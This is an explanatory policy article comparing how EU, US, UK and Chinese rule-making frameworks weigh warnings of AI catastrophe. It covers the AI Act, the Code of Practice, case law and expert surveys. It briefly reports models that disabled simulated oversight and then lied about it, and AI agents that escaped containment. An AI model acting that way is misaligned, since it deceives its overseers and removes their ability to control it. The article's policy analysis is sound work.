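# How the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and China weigh warnings of AI catastrophe

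## What a warning of AI catastrophe asks a government to decide

A catastrophic-risk claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement that advanced AI could cause mass death or comparable damage. Researchers and AI developers make these claims mostly about frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. A government that hears such a claim has to decide whether to write a rule, with no past disasters of the same kind from which to estimate the risk.

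A warning of AI catastrophe can be enough to justify action in one jurisdiction but require further analysis in another, because the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and China judge proposed rules differently. EU law contains the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious possible harm before science has settled whether it exists or how large it is. US agencies follow Circular A-4, a White House document on benefit-cost analysis, which compares a measure's gains and losses to society, in money as far as possible. British officials use the Treasury's Green Book, which relies on much the same comparison, called cost-benefit analysis. China has no single document of this kind.

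### A million deaths, by misuse or loss of control

A government might be warned that a frontier AI system could contribute to a million deaths through misuse or loss of control. Experts disagree by orders of magnitude about how likely that is.

The two pathways come from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the nearest thing governments have to a shared scientific account of general-purpose AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the evidence under a mandate from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. It makes no policy recommendations. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The published list of nominators includes China, the EU and the UK, but not the United States.

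The misuse most relevant to a toll of this size is using AI to help make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that one OpenAI model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing could not rule out the possibility that the models would help novices make such weapons. This uncertainty reflects the limits of the tests as well as the models' abilities. Treaties and security laws restrict experiments on weapon-making, so researchers often study harmless stand-in tasks instead. One such study found that an AI system without safeguards gave substantial help. Earlier studies, which used small samples and older models, found little or none. An attacker would still need equipment, regulated materials and the skill to carry out complex procedures.

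Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot easily regain control. For this to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Laboratory studies have shown part of this ability. Some models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not yet cause a real loss of control, partly because they failed at long tasks, though the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible result. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

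That judgement rests on evidence up to December 2025. In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described AI agents that had escaped their containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks. The reassuring part of the February assessment is therefore more out of date than the rest.

Bengio and colleagues give no death toll for either pathway. The figure of a million comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers.

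### What an official has to test

The causal pathway comes first because every later estimate depends on it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to break a pathway into parts. Each expert receives a full model of how the harm would come about, estimates each parameter separately and writes down a reason. The group then discusses the widest disagreements but does not have to agree.

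An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose a serious biological attack is attempted once in ten years, AI assistance raises its chance of success from 1% to 3%, and one success in twenty kills a million people. AI then raises the yearly chance of an attack that deadly by 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 10,000. In the warning, "contribute to" ought to refer only to the two percentage points that AI adds. Two experts whose final answers differ tenfold may disagree only about how hard it is to get the materials.

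An official judging the severity of a warning cannot read Saeri and colleagues' results as a forecast of deaths, because they counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale, such as global democratic collapse. They concede that these criteria may not be equivalent, and that "authoritarian lock-in" might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

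There are many estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from a panel that it questioned in May and June 2026. It asked about a slow future, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a result from a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

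| Who estimated | Outcome | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, mean (Saeri and colleagues) | "Catastrophic" harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 2030 | 21% |
| Experts, mean (Saeri and colleagues) | "Catastrophic" harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Experts, median (Forecasting Research Institute) | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
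| Experts, median (Forecasting Research Institute) | An AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.08% slow, 1% rapid |
| As above | As above | 2050 | 1% slow, 5% rapid |
| As above | As above | 2100 | 2% slow, 10% rapid |
| AI researchers, 2023 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) | Human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |

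Saeri and colleagues also cite earlier forecasting tournaments that put the chance of a catastrophe killing some 800 million people by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The 21.5% estimate is up to about two thousand times higher. Much of that gap arises because the forecasters were answering different questions, and none of these surveys asked only about a million deaths. A million deaths lies between the institute's two thresholds, so its experts' answer for 2050 should fall somewhere between 1% and 62%, a range too wide to be much help to anyone drafting a rule.

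Some of the disagreement is real, though. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the catastrophic end of the scale. Assumptions about progress matter as much. The institute's 2030 figure is more than twelve times as high in the rapid future as in the slow one. The choice of average also matters. In the 2023 survey the mean was three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers, so an official who quotes only one of the two figures favours one side without saying so.

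The Delphi figures are probably too high. Experts rated only the fields they claimed to know, and some had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They also note that specialists often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction. But the institute's superforecasters gave a 70% chance to the event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, above the experts' 62%.

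The predicted date of a catastrophe affects whether a government can make rules in time to prevent it. A government may have time for only one round of rule-making if the warning is about 2030, but could learn and revise its rules if the warning is about 2100. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A UN scientific panel raised the same concern in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), but Bengio co-chairs that panel, so its view is hardly independent of his.

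Last, a government has to judge what the proposed rule would achieve, which people who argue about the warning tend to skip. A rule can be useless even if the warning behind it is correct. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to imagine that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", and the estimates for weapons and for dangerous capabilities both fell to 12%. A minister can't attribute those drops of nine or ten percentage points to a particular bill, because the researchers deliberately kept the scenario vague and didn't ask which measures would work, and different experts may have pictured different policies.

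A government also has to decide whom a rule covers. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and users can remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. A rule that covered only the large chatbot companies would miss these tools.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Economists often reserve the word "risk" for cases where the probabilities are known well enough to use. A transport ministry, for example, can predict roughly how many people will die on the roads next year, though not which people. Under deep uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot agree on their probabilities, as is the case with the million-death warning.

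Expected value is each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, then summed. A 1% chance of a million deaths, with no deaths otherwise, has an expected toll of 10,000. For a proposed rule the figure that matters is the change:

expected deaths avoided = (probability without the rule − probability with it) × deaths if the catastrophe happens

Suppose a rule cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fifth. If the risk starts at 10%, the rule avoids 20,000 expected deaths. If it starts at 0.01%, the same rule at the same cost avoids 20. Analysts can use break-even analysis to calculate how large the benefit must be to cover the cost, but they still need to judge whether a benefit that large is believable.

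A tail risk is a small chance of extreme harm, such as a dam failing and flooding a town. Judged by expected value alone, ten thousand certain deaths are equal to a 1% chance of a million deaths, although a society can recover from the first in ways it may not recover from the second. Whether a government should give extra weight to avoiding the tail risk is a question of values that better forecasting will not answer.

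Some harms are unquantified, meaning that officials describe them in words because they can put no defensible number on their size or likelihood. An example is the loss of trust in elections after a wave of convincing forgeries. Such a harm is left out of the total, even though it may be the largest effect under consideration. Benefits can go unquantified too. In October 2025 the US office that reviews regulations listed gains from deregulation that need not be quantified, among them "increases in the scope of private freedom", according to The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025).

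### Four instruments of different legal kinds

The precautionary principle is part of EU law. The EU treaties make it a basis of environmental policy and the EU courts have applied it to public health, so a company can challenge a measure in court by arguing that it stretches the principle too far. The principle guides EU institutions, and member states when they act under EU law. It largely does not cover a defence ministry's own use of frontier AI, because the treaties leave national security to the member states.

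Circular A-4 ranks lower, as guidance that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues to federal agencies on the regulatory analysis Executive Order 12866 requires. The order gives nobody a right to sue over a poor analysis, and an administration can change the guidance without Congress's approval. OMB rescinded the 2023 version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records.

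The circular applies when an agency writes a rule. It does not cover statutes passed by Congress, state laws, the president's own orders or, most likely, commands about a single company's products. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on June 12, 2026, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. That was about as forceful a step as a government can take over a frontier model, but it does not look like the general rule-making that OMB wrote the circular for.

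The Green Book is UK Treasury guidance on how officials should appraise spending and regulation before ministers decide. For a proposed regulation, officials record the analysis in an impact assessment, which sets out the expected effects of the rule and its alternatives. A minister may choose an option that officials ranked lower, and Parliament can pass a statute regardless of the appraisal. The Green Book mostly does not cover a developer's voluntary promise to let government testers examine a model, because the promise is neither public spending nor regulation.

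In China, Communist Party leaders set priorities, the State Council (the cabinet) and the ministries turn them into regulations, and standards bodies write technical requirements. Officials may well weigh costs and benefits as they do this, but no single text sets out how to do so for every rule, so no text lists which decisions are exempt.

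## The European Union: acting on precaution, within legal limits

Defenders of the precautionary principle usually have in mind a harm that appears long after its cause. By the time doctors can prove that a chemical causes cancer, workers may have breathed it for twenty years, and no new rule can undo that exposure. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the EU's main official guide to the subject, argues that authorities can reduce such a risk only at the moment of exposure, "that is to say immediately", even if the illness comes decades later or affects another generation.

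Defenders of precaution argue that waiting for proof is itself a choice, and that the people who bear the risk are often not the ones who profit from the delay. Scientists can estimate how likely a harm is, but the Commission called the decision about how much risk a society should accept "eminently political". A society may also choose to spend more on protecting health than a purely financial comparison would justify, and EU judges have held that public health should weigh more than economic considerations. Defenders add that a company selling a product is often well placed to pay for the research, so a legislature may sometimes ask the company to show that the product is safe.

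This argument fits frontier AI rather well. People are exposed to a model's risks as soon as a developer releases it, and a developer cannot take back weights it has published. If a government waited for proof in the form of the first AI-assisted epidemic, people all over the world would already have copies of the model. The Commission's version of precaution requires officials to examine the drawbacks of both acting and not acting, which makes it less vulnerable to the common objection that precaution forbids both.

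### From a treaty article to a working test

The treaty basis for the precautionary principle is Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, but the treaty does not define the principle. The article also requires environmental policymakers to consider the available scientific data and the potential benefits and costs of "action or lack of action". *The precautionary principle*, a summary on the EU's legal portal, EUR-Lex, also lists food law, consumer policy and human, animal and plant health as areas where it applies. Judges did much to extend the principle to these areas. In 1998, ruling on the ban on British beef exports during the "mad cow" crisis, the Court of Justice held that EU institutions may protect human health before the "reality and seriousness" of a risk become fully apparent.

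AI is not on that list. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, rests on Article 114, which lets the EU remove barriers to trade between member states. When the Commission makes proposals about health or safety under that article, it must start from a high level of protection and consider new scientific findings. A warning about a million deaths concerns human health, so precaution can apply to it under Article 114. Precaution is much harder to apply to the "authoritarian lock-in" that Saeri and colleagues mentioned, because the Commission wrote its guide for dangers to health and the environment.

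Under the guide, officials first identify a harmful effect that a product or process might have. Scientists then evaluate it as fully as the data allow, noting at each stage how uncertain they are. Officials may invoke the principle only if scientists find signs of a danger but cannot determine how large or likely it is. Even then, politicians do not have to legislate and may instead fund research, warn the public or take no action.

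A precautionary measure has to be proportionate to the level of protection the EU has chosen, and it may not aim at zero risk. Officials should look for milder options that protect equally well, such as tighter controls or provisional limits, though the Commission accepted that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. Comparable cases need comparable treatment, so a rule may not arbitrarily single out products by country of origin. The measure should also resemble what the EU already does in equivalent fields where the science is complete. This last requirement is hard to apply to frontier AI because people disagree about which field is equivalent, and a regulator who compares it to medicines will want approval before sale, while one who compares it to office software will want almost no rules.

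Officials must also compare the likely short- and long-term consequences of acting with those of doing nothing. The Commission wanted an economic cost-benefit analysis wherever one is appropriate and feasible, but it let officials also consider factors such as whether the public would accept each option. A measure can therefore be lawful even if it does badly in economic terms. Officials keep a measure in force for as long as the evidence remains incomplete and the risk too high to impose on society. Meanwhile, research must continue, and officials must revise the measure if the results call for it. The guide sets no standard expiry date because the need for review depends on what scientists find.

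The Commission was more cautious about the burden of proof. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must show that a product is safe before they can sell it. For most other products, consumers or public authorities must show that there is a danger. A precautionary measure may shift that burden onto the producer, but the Commission refused to make this a general rule and left it to be decided case by case.

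The Commission's guide has some legal weight, although it is not legislation. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance confirmed that courts can hold an EU institution to guidelines it has published for itself, provided these give real directions and stay within the treaties. It is less clear how far the guide constrains Parliament and the Council, which negotiated the final AI Act.

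### Pfizer: what counts as conjecture

The court decided *Alpharma* on the same day as a better-known companion case, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*. Both concerned antibiotics that farmers mixed into feed to make animals grow faster. In December 1998 the Council of national ministers withdrew permission for four of them. It feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant and pass that resistance to humans, leaving doctors with fewer drugs that worked, though nobody had proved that this was happening. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of the four, virginiamycin, asked the court to annul the ban.

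Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, recounts that the ban had little official support. Denmark had acted first, relying on a report from its national veterinary laboratory. The laboratory conceded that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet use that class of antibiotics on people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted a new study on live rats. The committee said the study added nothing new, but the Council imposed the ban anyway.

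Pfizer and Alpharma argued that the Council was pursuing zero risk for political reasons. The judges rejected their claims but set limits on preventive measures that still matter. They held that such a measure may not rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" that science has not verified. The institutions do not need conclusive evidence, but the risk has to appear "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time".

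The judges expressly allowed the Council to act before harm occurred, saying that waiting would leave the precautionary principle "devoid of purpose". They did not allow it to act on a danger that had no scientific support. People sometimes shorten this to a rule against acting on hypothetical risks, which is misleading because in everyday speech any catastrophe that has not happened yet is hypothetical.

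Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), which reprints the court's press release, puts the test more simply by saying that a risk involves "some probability" that the harm will occur. Public authorities decide how much probability is too much, and in doing so may consider how severe and reversible the harm would be and whether it would appear late. The EU can therefore act on a lower probability when the harm would be more severe, such as a million deaths rather than a million mild rashes.

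Under *Pfizer*, though, a government cannot justify acting on a guess by pointing to how severe the harm would be. This differs from an expected-value calculation, in which a large enough death toll makes up for almost any probability, however weak the evidence for it.

The evidence doesn't have to be numerical. The Commission noted in its 2000 guide that the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, in a dispute about growth hormones in meat, had rejected the idea that a risk assessment must be quantitative. Politicians may also depart from what their scientific advisers recommend, because, as the judges put it, "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority." If they do, they must give reasons of a scientific standard at least equal to that of the advice.

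Alpharma's own drug, bacitracin zinc, raised a problem closer to AI, because the Council had banned it without asking the scientific committee about it. The judges accepted this because the institutions already knew a good deal about related antibiotics and had reliable international reports on resistance in general. Regulators of frontier models are in a similar position, since a new model can appear every few weeks and they will often have to judge it by what they know about its predecessors.

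Litigants can also use the principle against an institution that does too little. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* traces later pesticide cases in which litigants used it both as a "shield" for strict measures and as a "sword" against lenient ones. In 2007 Sweden used it to persuade the court to annul the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat.

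### Which parts of the million-death warning would pass

The Commission's guide divides a risk assessment into four components. The table applies them to the two pathways in the warning, using the evidence that Bengio and colleagues reviewed.

| Component | Misuse for biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the hazard | Models that match or beat experts at troubleshooting laboratory work | Models that disable simulated oversight and then lie about it |
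| How harm grows with the "dose" | Disputed: one study of stand-in tasks found substantial help, earlier ones little or none | No agreed link between a model's abilities and the damage it could do |
| Exposure | Anyone can download open-weight models, though few people want to build such weapons | Depends on how much freedom companies give AI agents |
| Overall likelihood and severity | No agreed figure | No agreed figure, and experts dispute whether it could happen at all |

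The misuse pathway would probably pass. Researchers can describe how the harm would come about and have tested parts of that process. The main uncertainty is how much AI would contribute, which is the kind of uncertainty that precaution is meant to cover. The Danish evidence in *Pfizer* was not obviously better, consisting of a plausible mechanism, some laboratory work and a use of the drug in human medicine that had barely begun.

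Loss of control is a harder case to judge. Here too, laboratory evidence supports a mechanism, and the harm depends on future use. But doctors had observed antibiotic resistance in patients around the world by 2002, while nobody has observed AI systems permanently escaping human control. A developer's lawyer would emphasize that difference. The escapes that Bengio described to the Security Council in September 2026 would help a regulator respond, because they happened outside a simulation, although they were far less serious than an event that kills a million people.

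A regulator could not defend the figure of a million as a prediction, because it is a threshold from a survey of beliefs and the court wanted scientific data. The regulator could still defend a rule without the figure, by pointing to the pathway and calling the possible harm very large. Claims of human extinction are harder to defend on this test, because the survey answers show that many researchers take extinction seriously but not how it would happen.

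EU judges review a measure based on the information that was available, or should have been, when lawmakers adopted it. Lawmakers adopted the AI Act in the first half of 2024, when the evidence on both pathways was weaker than it is now. A challenge to the original text would therefore have better prospects than a challenge to an identical rule adopted today.

A rule's chances of surviving a legal challenge depend on what it demands. A ban on training frontier models would need far more justification than a duty to test them. In *Alpharma*, the judges said they would strike down the measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim, and they gave the EU institutions similar latitude in assessing complex science. The case concerned farm policy, where EU lawmakers have wide discretion. A court would probably show some of the same restraint with AI, so a duty to look for dangers and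 report them would be very hard to overturn.

### How the AI Act turns uncertainty into duties

The EU chose roughly that kind of duty. Most of the AI Act concerns AI systems in particular uses, such as hiring or medical devices. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, and the strictest of them apply to models with "systemic risk".

The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models. The words "reasonably foreseeable" make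 the definition precautionary, since they allow the law to apply before anyone has been hurt.

Under the Act, a model's capabilities count as high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, but nobody can measure that reliably before the model exists. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, to train it. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), this threshold captured every frontier model of the time.

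A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, and may argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria for doing so, set out in an annex to the Act, include the size and quality of the training data, the model's autonomy and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can amend the threshold as training methods change, without new legislation.

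The presumption reverses the burden of proof on one limited point. The Commission does not have to show that a large model is dangerous before the duties apply, and a developer that wants to avoid them has to argue that its model is not. But this is very different from the system for medicines, because developers don't need a licence to sell a frontier model.

The Act's recitals describe the dangers lawmakers had in mind. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose but create no duties by themselves. Both halves of the million-death warning appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110*, which lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and the ways in which models might lower the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also lists offensive hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models,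 and single events that set off a chain reaction across a whole city or sector.

Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, take corrective action and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. Several of these duties produce information as well as safety. Officials can look at a developer's evaluation for evidence of how much a model helps would-be attackers, and at incident reports for evidence of how often AI agents evade their controls. This is close to what the Commission meant in 2000 when it said that a precautionary measure may make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence.

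### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

Article 55 is short and does not specify how much testing is enough. The EU left that to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025 after independent experts spent nine months drafting it. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

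The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes the precautionary principle by name in its chapter on safety and security. Signatories recognise the principle's "important role", particularly where missing or poor data do not yet permit a complete assessment. When they identify systemic risks, they are therefore to extrapolate from how fast people are adopting models and how fast research is advancing. A developer can't dismiss a danger merely because today's model does not yet pose it. An opponent might quote the paragraph on proportionality, under which the depth of assessment and paperwork should match the size of the risk.

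Under the Code, companies mainly use risk tiers to decide when a danger has become too great. Each signatory writes a safety framework that divides a systemic risk into tiers, sets out the safeguards needed at each tier, and explains how the company will judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company must confirm this framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. In the framework, it must also estimate when it will build a model that goes beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far. These estimates can be probability distributions and can draw on surveys and joint forecasts.

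Suppose a company defines two risk tiers for biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it helps trained biologists work faster, and the second if it enables novices to complete a difficult laboratory procedure that they would otherwise fail. The company's current model is in the first tier, and the company estimates a 40% chance of reaching the second within a year. It must already have described the safeguards it would need by then, perhaps filters on certain questions and better protection against theft of the model. If tests show that novices succeed with the next model, it is too late to argue about whether helping novices matters, because the company has already committed itself.

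A signatory must identify a model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable before putting the model on the market. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. Under Commitment 4, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the company uses the outcome to decide whether to go ahead. It must give an unredacted copy of its framework to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. After the launch, it reassesses the framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the framework is failing. Companies thus take on part of the review that the Commission asked of public authorities in 2000.

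When a company defines its tiers by ability, tests can show which tier a model is in, even if the company's experts disagree a thousandfold about the probability of a million deaths. Somebody still has to decide where the tiers go, which depends on how dangerous they think each level of ability is. People can still disagree about that, but the disagreement is narrower and easier to inspect.

### The rules that the impact assessment missed

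The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in 2021, along with an impact assessment. The proposal classified AI systems by use and had no category for general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added that category during negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The impact assessment therefore does not show whether the benefits of the systemic-risk rules exceed their costs, or whether a different threshold would have worked better.

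Even for the rules it did cover, the assessment had little evidence to draw on. The Commission admitted in it that robust evidence of harm from AI was "scarce", because the technology was new and nobody was monitoring it systematically (quoted in Ebers, 2024, *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*). Ebers criticises the Commission for relying heavily on a public consultation with closed questions and suggested answers, when it could have studied AI in actual use. That criticism has some force given the Commission's own guide, under which scarce evidence is a reason to invoke precaution, but only after an evaluation "as complete as possible".

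It is unclear whether anyone assessed the general-purpose rules later. Under a 2016 agreement between the EU institutions, Parliament and the Council assess the effects of their own substantial amendments when they consider it appropriate, so they were free not to. Ebers mentions no such assessment in his discussion of these rules. One may still exist, but a published study of the costs and benefits of the 10^25 line would have been an obvious target for a critic.

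Ebers gives a different account of the threshold's origin, in which France and Germany lobbied to keep two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it. If so, the threshold is in tension with the requirement to treat comparable products alike. It applies equally to French and American models, but negotiators may have chosen the number because of which companies would fall on each side.

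The missing assessment does not make the rules unlawful, but it leaves the EU without a good answer to a question officials are meant to ask under its own guide, which is what the measure would cost compared with doing nothing. The Code does not fill this gap, because companies that follow it judge whether a model's risks are acceptable, but nobody has to judge whether the whole arrangement is worth having.

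### Is "systemic risk" too vague to govern with?

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act writes scientists' uncertainty about AI permanently into law. The definition of high-impact capabilities is circular, since it refers to whatever the most advanced models can do at the time. The compute threshold is based on past models and does not indicate which dangers developers should look for. Because the Act does not settle what a systemic risk is, Carey argues, the companies that create the risks help to define them. They are likely to favour dangers that engineers can measure. Carey notes that drafts of the Code moved threats to fundamental rights into a list of risks for "potential consideration".

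Ebers objects that these rules abandon the principle behind the rest of the Act, that higher risks should bring stricter rules. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so regulators cannot judge how risky its use is. Computing power is a poor substitute for that judgment, because some smaller models are as dangerous as larger ones. Ebers also faults the Act as a whole for counting AI's possible harms but not its benefits. Ebers discloses that CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, supported the research, but the point about benefits does not depend on who paid for it. That point is close to what the Commission said in 2000 about examining the consequences of both action and inaction.

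Carey and Ebers both want these models regulated. Carey calls regulation "essential", and Ebers thinks guidelines, codes and technical standards can repair the Act without rewriting it.

Some of this repair has happened since Carey wrote about drafts of the Code. The final version names risks that every signatory must examine, including weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, so a developer can no longer claim not to know whether these count. Ebers also argued that systemic risk has nothing to do with the probability of a particular harm. Samwald and colleagues took the opposite view in the Code, under which signatories must consider both probability and severity when they are in doubt about the list of risks. They also encouraged safeguards that block help with weapons but preserve useful biomedical abilities, so the Code gives at least a little weight to benefits.

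The threshold is easier to defend if it is used only to select models for closer scrutiny. The developer of a harmless model above the line has to do some testing and paperwork, and the Commission can apply the rules to a dangerous model below it. This defence is weaker for the specialised biological tools that Bengio and colleagues described, because a tool that does only one kind of biology is not a general-purpose model. The systemic-risk rules would not cover it, however much computing power went into it. This is an example of what Ebers means by regulating the technology when the danger lies in the use.

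Carey's complaint about delegation is the hardest to answer, and the *Pfizer* ruling strengthens it. The judges let politicians overrule scientists because only politicians answer to the public for the level of risk it must bear. Under the Code, a company proposes its own tiers and its own standard of acceptable risk. Defenders can reply that the company knows its model best, that the AI Office sees the whole framework, and that signing the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The public authority therefore still makes the final decision in law. But the AI Office would need its own figure for acceptable risk to overrule a developer that accepts a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a million deaths, and neither the Act nor the Code supplies one.

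## The United States: benefits must justify costs

EU law does not specify how low the chance of a million deaths must be to be acceptable. American regulators are supposed to ask whether a proposed reduction in that risk is worth its cost. Under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993 and later presidents kept, an agency may regulate only after "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs". If the law allows a choice, the agency should choose the option with the largest net benefits.

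The best argument for this test is that it saves lives. Suppose one rule saves a life for every $500 million that companies spend on it, and another saves a life for every $5 million. A government that never compares them may adopt the first and neglect the second, even though the money that saves one person under the first rule could save a hundred under the second. Precaution alone does little to help officials notice this, because both hazards may be serious and scientifically plausible.

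To compare deaths with dollars, agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to lower their own risk by one in 10,000, the value is $13 million, roughly the figure US agencies use. At that value, a million deaths would be a loss of $13 trillion, around 40% of annual US output. Even a very small reduction in the probability of such a catastrophe would be worth a lot of money, provided someone can show that the rule achieves it.

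Analysts should also count the benefits lost through caution as costs. If a testing rule delays a model that would have helped chemists find new antibiotics, the longer wait for patients is one such cost. Ebers complained that the EU's AI Act leaves out such benefits.

Defenders also value having the analyst's assumptions in writing, because a developer or a campaigner can then challenge the one number that decides the result. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, say these analyses inform Congress, the courts and the public, and give critics a principled way to contest a proposal. Graham and Noe (2026) include a "societal well-being perspective" among the benefits of central review. An agency with a single mission, such as preventing attacks, can easily overlook how its rules affect everyone else.

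Environmentalists and trade unions long suspected that benefit-cost analysis was a way to block rules. Their suspicion has weakened as economists have got better at measuring health benefits. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026) cites scholars who have documented how the method can support protective regulation.

### From statute to analysis

If the Commerce Department wanted to make developers test their most capable models for help with biological weapons, and ban the release of any that failed, it would first need authority from a statute. An executive order cannot create powers that Congress has not granted, and no statute gives an agency general authority over frontier models. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government collect information about industries that matter to defence, but it would be a stretch to read it as allowing a ban on release.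 Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in 2024, judges choose the best reading of an unclear statute themselves instead of deferring to the agency's. A developer's lawyers would probably begin by arguing that the department lacks authority, and they could win on that point without addressing the risk of an epidemic.

The statute also determines how much the comparison of benefits and costs matters. Under the Clean Air Act, for instance, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) analyses the costs of national air-quality standards but may not consider those costs when setting the standards.

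If the department has the authority, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a part of OMB, decides whether the rule is "significant". A rule with a yearly effect on the economy of $100 million or more needs the full analysis. The Biden administration raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, and President Trump reversed the change in January 2025. The Federal Trade Commission and other independent agencies could regulate without OIRA's review until February 2025, when the White House began requiring it. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explained how to comply. The administration therefore could not avoid OIRA by giving the AI rule to the commission.

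The department's economists begin by explaining why the market will not solve the problem. For biological misuse, they can reasonably argue that a developer earns the profits from releasing a model, while strangers bear most of the harm from an epidemic. The economists next forecast what would happen without the rule. This is difficult because models improve so fast that a forecast made in spring may be wrong by autumn. Developers may also intend to run the same tests anyway, to satisfy the EU's Code of Practice or their own policies. If so, the American rule adds little cost or protection, and an analysis that credits it with the full benefit of testing is misleading.

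They then compare alternatives, which might include a duty to report test results without any ban, or a rule that applies only above a certain amount of computing power. They express each alternative's effects in dollars where they can, in other numbers where they cannot, and in words where no number is defensible.

### A catastrophe under the 2003 circular

Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, in force again since 2025, analysts should use break-even analysis when they cannot quantify an important benefit. A rule that costs $13 million a year and might prevent a million deaths would break even if it cut the yearly risk by one in a million. The department can do this calculation without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

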